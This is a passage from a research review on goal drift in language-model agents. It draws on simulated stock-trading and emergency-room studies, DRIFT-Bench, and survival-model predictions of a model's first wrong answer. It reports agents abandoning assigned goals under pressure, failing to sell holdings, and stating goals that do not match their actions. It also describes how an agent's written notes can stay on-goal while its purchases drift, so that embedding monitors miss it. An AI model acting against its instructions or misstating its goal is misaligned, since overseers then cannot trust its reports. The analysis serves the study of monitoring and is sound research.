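| Answers under explicit conditions | Breaking a condition the model has accepted |
| Performance during a debate | A lower task score than in an earlier turn |

*Stay Focused* (2025) uses the last of these for debates between several models. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that require planning, only 18.5% of drifting debates later recovered. A debate that goes in circles without changing its answer doesn't count as drifting, even if its wording changes a lot.

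Tool calls are less suitable as a measure of failure, because an agent can leave the usual path and still finish the task. They may work better as a predictor of failure.

### Wrong purchases and missing sales

Purchases measure goal drift especially clearly when no purchase can serve two goals. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put models in charge of a simulated stock portfolio, with instructions either to maximize profit or to minimize carbon emissions. The profitable stocks had high emissions, and the low-emission ones grew slowly. The agent received news articles and messages from investors and staff that pushed it towards the other goal but contained no instruction to switch.

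In a second setting, the agent had to maximize profit until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to minimizing emissions. The first phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters, and the agent had to notice for itself when it had ended.

Both scores compare a test run with a baseline run that has no outside pressure and no first phase:

drift through actions = baseline share of the budget invested in line with the goal − test share

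drift through inaction = test share of the final portfolio in the wrong stocks − baseline share

If the baseline agent invests 80% of its budget in line with the goal and the test agent 60%, the action score is 0.2. If the test agent ends with 40% of its portfolio in the wrong stocks and the baseline agent with 5%, the inaction score is 0.35. Arike and colleagues set negative differences to zero before averaging over 20 runs, which creates a small noise floor. Two runs with differences of 0.1 and −0.1 would average 0.05 instead of 0.

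The experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt simply stated the goal, action scores after 30 quarters of pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. A stronger prompt, which told the agent to pursue only its own goal and ignore the other, significantly reduced drift in every model.

Switching goals was harder, even with the stronger prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's action score stayed at zero in all 240 runs, including those with a first phase of 64 quarters (about 86,000 tokens). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of 16 quarters. Without outside pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku made almost no wrong purchases, but the longer the first phase had lasted, the more it failed to sell the stocks it had bought then. Inaction scores were consistently higher than action scores across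 the models. Text embeddings may miss these failures to act, because an agent that fails to sell may write nothing about it.

Arike and colleagues also tested whether length alone caused the drift. They replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so the content of the history mattered more than its length.

In another test, the researchers replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless sentences. Drift increased with the number of these replies, which suggests to them that agents copy patterns from their context. They call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant. An agent that copies nonsense also stops making purchases, so it gets a high drift score without having adopted another goal.

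At the end of each run, the agent answered a question about its goal, and a second model classified the answer. Models with higher drift scores tended to state a wrong or mixed goal more often. An agent's text can therefore contain evidence of goal drift, at least when the agent is asked about its goal. But after long first phases without outside pressure, GPT-4o drifted more than Claude 3.5 Haiku by both scores and still stated a drifted goal less often.

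### Drift inherited from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* repeated the trading experiments between December 2025 and February 2026. The newer models were GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the last two both with and without extended reasoning. The follow-up measures drift from the current portfolio:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

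When the agent has invested everything, the score equals the share in the wrong stocks. A portfolio with 70% in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. The score returns to zero if the agent corrects its portfolio, whereas the earlier action score still included old mistakes.

In the original pressure test, with profit as the goal, all the newer models stayed at zero over 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations. Each model then received the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted towards low emissions, and continued the run for ten quarters.

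Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble following it. Each model continued the same history from a single GPT-4o mini run ten times, so a different history might have given different results.

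In a harder version, GPT-4o mini completed a 32-quarter phase of minimizing emissions, plus ten quarters when it should have been maximizing profit. Of the models that then took over, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others named the right goal and invested new money correctly, but kept the old low-emission stocks.

The same mistake occurred without a takeover. In one transcript, Qwen3-235B wrote that profit was now its only objective and called two of its holdings "prime candidates for sale", but it kept them because nobody had told it to sell.

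Some of this behavior may come from unclear instructions. With a prompt that didn't mention existing holdings, GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the goal after a takeover. Once the researchers added a line saying that the goal also applied to existing holdings, the model followed it consistently. The portfolio score can therefore reflect a misunderstanding as well as a change of goal.

In a different experiment, some models failed because they did not change their behaviour. A model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers rewrote its standing instructions to require low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept buying for profit, so displacement from their earlier outputs would probably have been low.

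The researchers also tried a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in a queue. Most models recovered well there after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The researchers suggest that models recovered better than in the portfolio task mainly because the queue required simpler actions.

### When the wording stays the same

In an invented trading log, an agent has $10 million to invest each quarter and a goal of minimizing emissions. A monitor embeds only the agent's written notes, which can stay constant while the agent's purchases go from serving that goal to working against it.

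| Quarter | Note | Solar | Oil | Note's similarity to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Our only goal is to minimize emissions. I have invested the full budget." | $10m | $0 | 0.84 |
| 2 | The same note | $8m | $2m | 0.84 |
| 3 | "Minimizing emissions remains our only goal. The full budget is invested." | $4m | $6m | 0.85 |
| 4 | The same note as in quarter 3 | $0 | $10m | 0.85 |
| 5 | The same note as in quarter 3 | $10m | $0 | 0.85 |

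Similarity to the goal rises slightly while the agent moves its money into oil. After four quarters, $18 million of its $40 million is in oil. If prices haven't changed and the baseline agent bought only solar, the action score and the follow-up's portfolio score are both 0.45.

In the fifth quarter, the agent buys the right stock again but doesn't sell its oil holdings, so 36% of the portfolio still conflicts with the goal. Neither the note nor the latest purchase reveals this. Embedding the purchase orders might not help much, because only a company's name and an amount would change, and the reversal audit showed that such edits can change an embedding very little.

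Real agents sometimes change their wording as they drift. In one transcript from the follow-up, GPT-4o mini identified the most profitable stock, then bought a cleaner one and wrote of a need to "pivot towards a more sustainable focus". A text monitor might have flagged that run.

### Broken commitments in DRIFT-Bench

An agent can also keep its overall goal but break conditions it has already accepted. To measure this, *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) introduces DRIFT-Bench, a set of 816 test problems about logic puzzles, schedules and seating plans. Each problem runs for four to ten turns, and every turn adds one to three conditions and requires a complete answer.

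A program extracts the conditions and keeps them in a list called the ledger. A solver then checks whether all the conditions can be true together and whether the model's answer satisfies them. Kawada calls the failure a contradiction if the conditions conflict, and drift if they are compatible but the answer breaks one. For example, a model drifts if it accepts that Bob can't work on Tuesday and then schedules him for Tuesday.

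Kawada also tested a repair procedure that tells the model what went wrong and gives it up to two more attempts.

| Model | Accuracy without repair | Accuracy with repair | Drift as a share of remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2% | 30.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.9% | 38.2% | 98.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.8% | 68.7% | 99.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.1% | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The last column covers only errors that remained after repair, because Kawada didn't have the same records for the other methods. The design also makes contradictions rare. Every problem has a solution at every turn, so the ledger can become contradictory only if the program records a condition that the user never set. During the repair runs, the check for contradictions failed 219 times and the check for drift failed 34,133 times.

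Kawada concludes that models forget their commitments, but the problems may instead become too hard as conditions accumulate. Showing the model the ledger, without repair, changed accuracy by between −3.0 and +2.5 percentage points. If forgetting were the main cause, a written reminder should have helped more. Giving the model all the conditions in one message would show how much of the failure comes from the puzzle rather than the conversation.

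A different benchmark with almost the same name separates memory from compliance more directly. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), a model develops a proposal over several turns and has to restate the original constraints near the end. A run counts as "knows-but-violates" if the model restates the constraints with at least 80% accuracy but its final proposal stretches or breaks one of them.

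Turn number strongly predicts failure in DRIFT-Bench. With repair, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 93% at the first turn to 40% at the tenth. If the model had a 93% chance of satisfying each turn's conditions, independently of the others, it would satisfy all ten sets 0.93¹⁰ = 48% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, the same calculation gives 0.72¹⁰ = 4%, and its actual accuracy was 6%. Much of the decline could therefore come from the growing number of conditions, without the model getting worse at satisfying each one. To be useful, a drift score would have to predict failure better than this calculation does.

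### Predicting the first wrong answer

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) directly tested whether embedding distances predict failure, defined as the model's first wrong answer. It used 700 questions from 39 subjects and kept only conversations in which the model's first answer was correct. Up to eight follow-up messages then questioned that answer or pressed the model to change it. The data contained 36,951 turns from nine models: GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120b, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3 and Mistral Large.

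They computed three distances at each turn:

| Feature | Definition | Texts embedded |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-prompt drift | Cosine distance between the user's current and previous messages | User's messages only |
| Context-to-prompt drift | Cosine distance between the conversation so far and the user's current message | Both speakers' messages |
| Cumulative drift | Sum of all prompt-to-prompt distances so far | User's messages only |

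Li and colleagues analyzed the results with survival models, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. The hazard at a given turn is the probability that the language model answers incorrectly at that turn, given that all its earlier answers were correct. If the hazards at the first three turns are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, the probability of answering correctly at all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.65.

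One of their models, the Cox model, assumes that each feature multiplies the hazard:

hazard = baseline hazard at that turn × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here each x is a feature and each β is its estimated effect. A second type of model estimates how much each feature lengthens or shortens the time until failure.

Prompt-to-prompt drift had the strongest effect, with a hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. If that ratio is for a full unit of cosine distance, an increase of 0.2 would multiply the hazard by 4.7^0.2, or about 1.4. Li and colleagues rank context-to-prompt drift second in importance. Higher cumulative drift was associated with later failure, which they interpret as a sign that models adapt to a changing conversation.

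Prompt-to-prompt and cumulative drift are computed only from the user's messages. If one model repeats its correct answer and another changes its answer, both get the same scores as long as the user's messages are the same. Only context-to-prompt drift includes the model's text, and it mixes that text with everything the user has written. The result therefore shows how changes in the user's messages relate to errors, not how drift in the model does.

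Even the effect of the user's messages is hard to interpret. The follow-ups came from eight fixed templates that applied different kinds of pressure, so the distance between two messages depends mainly on which template followed which. If a very forceful message also had unusual wording, its force could cause an error that seemed to result from the distance. Rewording the messages without changing their force would separate the two effects.

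Selection could make cumulative drift look protective even without any adaptation. Suppose 50 of 100 conversations are firm, because they concern questions on which the model never changes its answer. The other 50 are shaky, and the model fails in half of them after an abrupt message and in 10% after a mild one. An abrupt message then leaves 50 firm and 25 shaky conversations, while a mild one leaves 50 firm and 45 shaky. If a mild message comes next, the hazard (the chance of failure at that message) is 2.5/75 = 3.3% in the first group and 4.5/95 = 4.7% in the second. The first group has more past drift and a lower hazard only because more of its shaky conversations have already failed.

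Cumulative drift also grows with every turn. If each new message lies 0.5 from the last, a conversation that fails at turn 2 has a total of 0.5 and one that reaches turn 8 has a total of 3.5. The models of time until failure use summaries of the whole conversation, so the total may partly stand in for the conversation's length. Elsewhere, the paper reports the opposite pattern, with conversations in the top quarter for cumulative drift surviving a median of 4.2 turns, compared with at least 7.8 for low-risk ones.

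**What the warning system adds.** Li and colleagues turned one survival model into an alarm for failures in the next two turns, and compared it with a simple threshold on drift:

| Alarm | Failing conversations warned in time | Surviving conversations with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Survival model | 76% | 19% |
| Drift threshold | 62% | 32% |

The median warning came two turns before the failure. Failing conversations were more likely than surviving ones to cross the drift threshold, so the drift features carry some information. But the survival models also use the model's identity, the subject, the difficulty of the question and the length of the prompt. Li and colleagues don't report results for a version without the drift features or for an alarm based only on turn number, so it isn't clear how much drift adds to the simpler predictors.

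Two details make the evaluation harder to trust. The test set is described as a fifth of the data, which should be more than 800 conversations, but the comparison covers only 140. One survival model also has a prediction error of exactly 0.000 at the eighth turn. A real forecast is unlikely to be perfect when 52 of the 140 conversations survived and 88 failed, so the calculation may have used information about how each conversation ended.

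### The missing link to goal drift

None of these studies shows that the embeddings of an agent's own outputs change before its actions start to serve another goal. Li and colleagues link embedding distances to wrong answers, but they mostly embed the user's text. The two trading studies measure goal drift, and DRIFT-Bench measures broken commitments, but none of the three uses embeddings.

Indirect evidence suggests that drift scores may not predict failures of behaviour well. The Goal Drift Index was nearly as high in domains without constraint violations as in the one with many, and in *Drift No More?*, reminders hardly changed semantic similarity.

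Researchers could use the trading simulation to test directly whether drift scores predict behaviour. They could embed the agent's notes each quarter, compute their similarity to the goal and their displacement from the first note, and use these scores to predict the next quarter's purchases and sales. They would need to compare runs with the same model, goal and prompt, and score wrong purchases separately from failures to sell.

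The comparison should include the quarter number, the length of the note and the agent's current purchases. Current purchases may be the hardest of these to beat. *Capable but Unreliable* found that one unusual tool call makes another more likely. If the same is true of wrong purchases, a monitor that checks what the agent has just bought could outperform one that embeds what it writes.
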